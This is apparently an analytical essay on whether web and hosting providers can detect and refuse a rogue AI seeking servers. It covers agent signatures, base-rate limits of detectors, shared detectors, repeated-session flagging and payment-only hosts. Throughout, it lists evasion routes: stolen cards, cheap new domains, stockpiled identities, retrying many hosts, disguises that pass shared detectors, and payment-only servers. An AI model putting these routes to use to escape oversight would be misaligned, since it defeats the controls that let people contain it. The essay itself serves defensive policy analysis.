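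Widespread signing hardly changes what a provider can infer from a missing signature, because people still make up nearly all unsigned visitors. But if the provider already knows that an unsigned visitor is an agent, widespread signing raises the chance that it is harmful about ninefold. The reply therefore works only for a provider that can detect agents.

It also requires honest operators to gain something by signing. Suppose a share $w$ of sites lets an agent in if it signs, while the others refuse any agent they recognise. Suppose also that every site refuses unsigned agents when it detects them, which happens with probability $d$. A signed agent gets into a share $w$ of sites and an unsigned one into $1-d$. Signing gives the agent more access only if

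$$w + d > 1$$

If 60% of sites welcome signed agents and detectors catch 30% of unsigned ones, an agent reaches 60% of sites by signing and 70% by hiding, so an honest operator would lose access by signing. If detectors caught half of the unsigned agents, signing would give more access than hiding. Sites also differ in value, and an operator may care more about Amazon than about a thousand small shops. Amazon's policy gives a shopping agent a strong reason to hide, whereas Shopify's higher rate limits give it a reason to sign.

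A hosting company that wants agents as customers is in a better position than Amazon, because an honest agent risks little by identifying itself there. But the agent may still not sign its requests if unsigned scripts already work. The host would have to offer something extra for signing, such as faster approval of large orders.

### Admitting, challenging or refusing unsigned visitors

If a provider admits unsigned visitors on the same terms as everyone else, human visitors and the users of honest agents lose nothing. The provider pays for any fraud and extra traffic, and outsiders are harmed if a rogue AI uses an account with the provider to attack or deceive them.

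Challenging unsigned visitors puts much of the burden on people, since they are the largest unsigned group and some of them fail puzzles that the best agents usually pass. The provider could challenge only the visitors that a detector flags as suspicious, which would spare most people.

A provider could also lower the limit for suspicious software unless it signs its next request. A large operator could sign with almost no effort, but a hobbyist would have to set up keys and possibly apply to a registry. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) supports verifiable identity for agents, but with simple registration and exemptions for small developers. A rogue AI could pose as a small developer, so exempt agents would also need a low limit on what they can do.

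Refusing undeclared agents harms their users most. Some will not know that their agent doesn't sign its requests, and some may use it because they find a mouse or a complicated form difficult. People the provider mistakes for agents also lose access.

A provider can't refuse everyone who doesn't sign, because that would shut out its human customers. It first has to detect which unsigned visitors are agents, and it will make mistakes. If 10,000 people sign up in a month and the detector has a false positive rate of 1%, the provider will refuse 100 of them. They can't clear themselves by signing, because an ordinary browser has no key to sign with. The provider would need to offer them another way to show they are human, such as a personhood credential or a conversation with its staff.

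The Muse case shows that a site can successfully refuse a popular agent that doesn't declare itself. Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits without help from Meta. But Amazon can afford a team to do this, and Muse was publicly available for its engineers to study. A small host looking for an unknown agent has neither advantage.

A host could require signatures on every request to its API, which is meant only for software, without turning away anyone who uses the website. However, thousands of existing customers run unsigned scripts, such as nightly backups, and each would have to get a key or pay somebody else to sign. The host's API token already shows which account sent a request, so this work would often bring customers little gain.

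Taylor recommends setting rules for each part of a site rather than for each kind of visitor. A host could let anyone read its price list, challenge unsigned automation that opens an account, and refuse only large, unsigned automated orders. Few human customers order fifty machines within a minute of signing up, so refusing those orders would rarely affect a person.

### When a rogue AI signs

If signed agents get better treatment, a rogue AI has a reason to sign too. The easiest way is to rent a commercial agent or cloud browser whose operator signs the requests. The host can then complain to the operator, which can end the session, close the account and look up who paid for it. The payment record may identify an ordinary abuser, but a rogue AI may have used a stolen card whose owner knows nothing about the agent. Closing the account would still cut off the AI's access to the browser, although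 an AI that runs on its own server would survive and could look for another service.

Blocking the service's signature would also shut out its other customers. That would be reasonable if the company ignores complaints, but excessive if the problem is a single bad account.

Some schemes try to make the payment trail more useful. Akamai describes one called KYAPay, which links each payment to who is acting and on whose behalf. This would help a host trace an agent if the scheme had checked the identity properly, but not much if the AI had bought or stolen a genuine identity.

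A signature also can't show what software is using it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a simple scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity. Likewise, if a rogue AI took over an honest agent's account and keys, a host would see no change in the signature. Taylor therefore advises providers to keep monitoring how signed agents behave.

### The price of a new key

A rogue AI could instead sign with a key of its own. The host would then have no service to complain to, but it could block the agent's identity and recognise the agent if it came back using the same key.

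The host should usually block the whole domain that holds the agent's key directory, unless the domain belongs to a service where many unrelated customers publish their pages. Blocking only the key achieves little, because the agent can generate another in less than a second at no cost and publish it in the same directory. Blocking the directory's exact address is better, but the agent can get another address for free by creating a new subdomain.

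A new domain costs roughly ten dollars a year. At a host that accepts any valid signature, a blocked agent could buy one and return within minutes. Getting onto an approved list takes more work. An operator has to fill in Cloudflare's form and prove control of its key directory with a signature from every key in it. Neither step is difficult for a capable AI, so the main obstacle is Cloudflare's review of the application, whether by staff or software.

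Hosts can make a blocked identity harder to replace by making newcomers wait for higher limits. If each new domain could rent only one small server for its first three months, an agent that lost its old identity would have to wait three months before it could rent more. This works well against someone who did not plan ahead. But an AI could register twenty domains in advance for about $200, send a few harmless signed requests from each, and keep the rest ready for when a host blocked the first.

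A refundable deposit would be harder to get round. If a host asked each new signer for $500 and kept it after serious abuse, twenty spare identities would tie up $10,000. Large operators would hardly notice the deposit, but it would deter some hobbyists. Honest customers would also need a way to appeal if the host kept their money by mistake.

Srinivasan describes another possibility, in which an agent proves its identity with a cryptocurrency wallet and builds up a reputation across services, for example 10,000 transactions without a violation. This would give an agent a reason to protect an established identity, but also a reason to fake one by trading with itself through several wallets. A host would therefore need to know who the other parties were before trusting the total.

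## Can detection find a rare AI customer across many providers?

A host that takes deposits or makes newcomers wait protects only itself, because a rogue AI that it turns away can apply to another host. To keep such an AI from renting anything, nearly all providers would have to find a few accounts among millions.

### A hundred agents among a million accounts

A hypothetical hosting company has 1,000,000 accounts. Undeclared AI agents run 100 of them and people run the rest. The company's detector catches 99% of the agents and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it finds 99 agents. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which is 9,999 people. Only about 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct.

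If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that agents run, $t$ the share of agents that the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the same numbers in a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and a disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is.

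The next table shows the hosting company's results as its false positive rate falls, first with a detector that catches 99 of the 100 agents and then with one that catches only 50.

| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right (99 caught) | Share of flags that are right (50 caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 33% |
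| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 83% |

Halving the number of agents caught changes the share of correct flags much less than cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten. Axelsson found the same for software that watches a computer network for intruders. On a hypothetical network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of the intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

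It is hard even to show that a detector is this good. To be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.01%, a company would have to test it on about 30,000 human customers without a mistake. The largest human group in the fingerprinting studies of 2026 was 56 students, and a perfect score on 56 people is compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 5%.

Most of the 100 agents are probably harmless as well. If one of them is a rogue AI, the company has to find it among 10,098 flagged accounts at the 1% rate, or among 199 at the 0.01% rate.

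The share of correct flags will rise as agents become more common, but this won't help find the rogue AI. Suppose agents run 100,000 of the accounts instead of 100. The original detector then flags 99,000 agents and 9,000 people, so 92% of its flags are right, but the one rogue AI is now among 108,000 flagged accounts. In the SEON poll that Biometric Update cites, 68% of American adults said they use an agent for a personal task at least once a week.

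### What a provider does with ten thousand flags

Suppose again that each good customer is worth $200 to the host. No sensible host would close all 10,098 flagged accounts, because that would cost it about $2 million in lost human customers, and most of the 99 agents it removed would have been paying their bills too.

The host could review the accounts first. At $5 per review, it would spend about $50,000, or $510 for each agent it found. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the reviews would cost about $1,000 in total. But the reviewer needs evidence that the detector did not use, such as a phone call with the customer or a complaint from another company. An agent with a valid card and no complaints could easily pass.

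Reviewers also have to keep taking the flags seriously. Axelsson knew of no experiments on computer security staff, but drew on studies of people who monitor alarms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false, whereas 99% of the flags at the imagined hosting company would be false.

There is little public evidence of what hosts do with flags, but some companies have described their concerns. In Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, Ilya Grigorik, an engineer at Shopify, warns that each additional challenge or false positive can lose a shop a sale. Chatterjee and colleagues worry about losing the agent itself, which "may choose to deploy elsewhere" if it gets stuck at a sign-up page. This is one reason Cloudflare offers accounts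 without a sign-up.

Companies with these worries will probably respond to most flags with an extra check or a lower limit, and close accounts only when they see abuse. That is reasonable for most customers, but it lets a rogue AI that behaves well stay even after a detector has correctly flagged it. Amazon did block Meta's assistant, but it wanted such agents out of its store, while a host that earns money from agents has an incentive to keep them.

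According to Rijo, Cloudflare argued in November that a site could once block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask people to switch them off, but that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But it is probably right about a business whose customers mostly arrive through agents, because blocking agents would turn away most of its customers.

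### A hundred hosts

Suppose a rogue AI applies to $n$ hosts and each one refuses it with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is

$$1-r^n$$

If each of 100 hosts refuses with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one accepts is about 63%.

| Hosts | Each refuses 90% of the time | Each refuses 99% | Each refuses 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
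| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The first row is relevant to an AI that needs a very large cluster of machines, since few companies rent those out. An AI that needs only one small server can try many more providers.

A host refuses an AI only if it detects the AI and then acts on the flag. If a host's detector catches 99% of agents but the host turns away only half of those it catches, it refuses 49.5% of agents. An AI that tried five such hosts would have a 97% chance of getting an account.

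Hosts also differ. With separate refusal probabilities $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n$, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1-r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$$

If one host accepts everybody, its $r$ is zero and the AI is certain to find a server, however good the other 99 are at detecting it. Improving the best detectors therefore does little to stop the AI while some hosts have no detector or ignore the one they have.

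### When hosts share a detector

Many real hosts buy protection from the same few companies, so their decisions aren't independent. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026.

If all 100 hosts use the same detector, which catches 99% of agents and always gives the same verdict on the same agent, the AI's chance of getting at least one account is 1%. It would be 63% if each host's detector made errors independently. An AI that gets past the shared detector is accepted by all 100 hosts. The average number of hosts that accept the AI is one in both cases.

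A shared detector therefore makes it much harder for an AI to get a single server, but easier to get accounts at fifty hosts, because fifty independent hosts would practically never all make the same mistake. If three detection companies split the 100 hosts between them, the AI would have about a 3% chance of getting past at least one company.

The 1% figure applies only if the AI is like a random draw from the agents used to test the detector. An AI that can try different disguises may find one that works, and that disguise will probably work at every host with the same product. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenClaw, the open-source agent, passed every defence they tested, including Cloudflare's free ones. A hundred hosts that relied only on those defences would probably all have let it in.

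Shared errors also harm human customers more than independent ones. If hosts make independent errors, a person wrongly refused by one host can go to another. If all 100 hosts use the same detector, with a false positive rate of 1%, they would all refuse the same 1% of people.

The best reason to share is that a company working for many hosts can see patterns that no single host can. If someone signs up with forty hosts from one network address in an afternoon, each host sees only one new customer. A detection service that protects all forty can notice the pattern, and when one host finds an abusive account, the service can warn the others.

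Stripe is in a good position to share such warnings. TopStar AI reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that Stripe Projects, the service through which agents open Cloudflare accounts, had grown to 49 providers. The user terms (Stripe, 2026) let Stripe pass a customer's name, email address and Stripe account identifier to each provider, and suspend a user at any time. They also exclude anyone Stripe has already removed from another of its services. If one provider reported a rogue AI, Stripe could stop it from buying through Projects from any of the 49 providers.

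But a rogue AI that took over somebody's Stripe login would reach all 49 providers with the same trusted identity. Stripe's default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so the AI could spend up to $4,900 a month across all 49. Not all of the providers sell computing power. Stripe also shows the account's owner the spending at every provider in one place, so an owner who looked might notice.

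### Sixty looks at the same customer

People who are more optimistic about detection point out that a provider sees a customer many times. Suppose a weak detector catches an agent in only 5% of its sessions and wrongly flags a person in 0.1% of theirs. If sessions are independent, the chances of at least one flag in 60 sessions are

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 95\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.999^{60}\approx 6\%$$

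for the agent and the person respectively.

At the company with a million accounts, this would flag 95 of the 100 agents, along with about 58,000 people. The extra sessions find more agents, but only 0.2% of the flagged accounts would belong to agents, compared with 0.5% after a single session.

The company can do much better by waiting for several flags. An agent would average three flags in 60 sessions, while most people would get none.

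| Flags required in 60 sessions | Agents caught | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 58,258 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 81 | 1,703 | 5% |
| 3 | 58 | 33 | 64% |

This result is remarkable for a detector that misses 95% of agents in any one session, and it is the strongest case for patience. But it depends almost entirely on the sessions being independent.

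Detection errors usually aren't independent across sessions, because whatever caused the first error tends to be there again next time. A person who browses through a VPN or fills in forms by dictation will do so in most sessions. An agent whose harness hides its pointer movements well in one session will hide them equally well in the next.

In the extreme case, the detector would give each customer the same result in every session. It would flag 5 agents and 1,000 people in the first session, then the same 1,005 accounts in each of the other 59. All of them would meet the three-flag rule, but only 0.5% would be agents, and the company would learn nothing from the later sessions.

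Real customers fall somewhere in between, but even a small amount of dependence is enough to invalidate the table's figures. Suppose 100 of the company's nearly one million human customers have unusual software that triggers the detector in half of their sessions. All 100 would soon have three flags. Agents would then make up about 30% of the accounts caught by the three-flag rule, down from 64%.

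Further sessions are most useful when they bring a different kind of evidence, such as a new type of task, an updated detector or a complaint from another company. Sixty logins to the same control panel, each followed by the same two clicks, provide little more evidence than one.

The company also has to decide how long to wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as an optimisation problem in which hackers are a small share of users and acting on every alarm is expensive. It derives the best waiting time, then a simpler rule that companies could use in practice. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms, as in the table.

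If each session has a 5% chance of being flagged, an agent takes an average of 60 sessions to collect three flags, which is more than a year if it logs in once a week. An agent can also keep flags from adding up by moving to a new account, unless the provider can link the two accounts.

### Accounts that programs normally run

All these calculations assume that agents do something that most customers don't. At a hosting company this is doubtful, since scripts are normal there.

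Suppose that 99% of the accounts run by AI send most of their requests automatically, and that 95% of other accounts do the same. Evidence of automation multiplies the odds that an account is run by AI by only

$$\frac{0.99}{0.95}\approx 1.04$$

If an account had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being AI before the host noticed the automation, the chance is still very nearly 1 in 10,000 afterwards. Automation is becoming a weak sign even on ordinary websites. *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is automated.

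Requests to an API also lack the mouse movements and typing rhythm that identified agents in the browser experiments, but the host still sees the order and timing of the account's commands.

The order of the commands might help identify an agent. A fixed script that meets an error tends to stop or repeat itself, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else. The fingerprinting studies covered web pages, so they don't measure how well this would work. At best, it would separate agents from fixed scripts. It would not separate an AI customer from the coding agents many developers now use to manage their servers, because those agents would read the error message too.

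The host can also monitor what the account does and close it if it attacks other machines or sends spam, without deciding whether an AI is responsible. Axelsson describes two ways to detect such conduct. One compares activity with a list of known attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. The other learns what is normal for a customer and flags departures from it, but an attacker can gradually train it to treat bad behaviour as normal. This would be even easier for a rogue AI that opened its own account, because the system would have only the AI's own activity from which to learn what was normal for that customer.

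Some providers detect software in order to help it. When Cloudflare's command-line tool, Wrangler, detects that nobody has logged in and that it is running without a person at the keyboard, it prints instructions for getting a temporary account. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* describes these instructions as guidance for the agent.

### Who answers for an agent's account

Providers that admit agents could still require a person to be responsible for each account, so they have someone to contact when a flag looks serious. Their requirements in 2026 vary widely.

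The terms of Stripe Projects require the user to be an adult acting as a business or a professional, not as a consumer. The user is responsible for every purchase the agent makes, even if the agent exceeded its authority or bought something because of a hallucination. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. The provider, not Stripe, is the seller, and any dispute about the service is between the provider and the user.

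These terms determine who pays when an honest user's agent makes a mistake. They are weaker evidence that the user exists, because Stripe says only that it "may" verify identity.

Stripe is also testing a version for companies that build software on behalf of their users. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, documentation for a private preview in November 2026, says the account owner may have to give a legal name and date of birth and confirm an email address with a one-time code. The requirements vary by country and account type. Platforms must get approval from an authorised user before buying or deleting anything, and must not let a coding agent call the interface directly.

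This puts another company between the agent and the host, and that company has its own customers to check. An AI could enter a name and a date of birth, but a platform that enforced the approval rule would make unattended purchases harder.

Cloudflare requires much less for a temporary account. The tool prints a notice that continuing means accepting the terms of service, and a human becomes responsible only by claiming the account. Before creating the account, Cloudflare requires a proof-of-work calculation. Its sample calculation takes 16 million steps, each depending on the one before, and an ordinary computer can probably finish it in under a minute. Cloudflare also limits how often it creates these accounts and may reject requests that fail other abuse checks.

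Each account's database can hold 100 megabytes, and the agent can upload at most 1,000 files of up to 5 megabytes each. This is far too little to run a large model, but it might be enough to pass messages or store some files for an hour. When the account expires, the agent can ask for another, so the provider gets many short histories instead of one long one. The three-flag rule would then work only if Cloudflare could recognise a returning agent.

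Agents are also getting their own ways to pay. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes a main wallet that belongs to a person with a Cloudflare account, and smaller wallets that the person gives to agents. The owner sets the spending limit and can restrict where an agent buys. According to Fortune (2026), the agent can deal with sellers under a pseudonym. The payment features were not yet live when Cloudflare announced the wallets in August.

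At the end of September, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that the selling side was in a closed test for eligible American buyers and sellers. An agent pays a small fee per use in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and no human has to sign up for a subscription or enter a card number. Cloudflare would presumably know which account funded the wallet, but the seller might know only that somebody had paid.

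Financial companies, which usually check customers more carefully than hosts do, are also preparing for agents. Biometric Update cites a survey by Signicat, an identity company, in which 95% of financial providers planned to support applications started by authorised AI agents. These agents still act for a customer, so supporting them need not weaken checks, and some providers were already worried about how to confirm the customer's consent.

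A few services don't require a person to be involved. Alchemy, which sells access to blockchain data, lets an agent use a cryptocurrency wallet both to identify itself and to pay, with "no human in the loop". The agent asks for data, the server replies with a price, and the agent pays and gets access. An AI can't do much damage by reading blockchain records, but providers can also sell computing power this way.

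prim-sh, a small service that rents out servers, works this way. It has no accounts, passwords or identity checks, and it treats payment as sufficient authentication. Its price list includes a machine with a graphics processor that could run a small language model, for $1.10, apparently per hour. The service may have very few customers, and an AI that needed a large cluster would have to look elsewhere. But a service that asks only for payment has no reason to refuse a rogue AI with money, so in the calculation for 100 hosts its probability of refusal would be close to zero.
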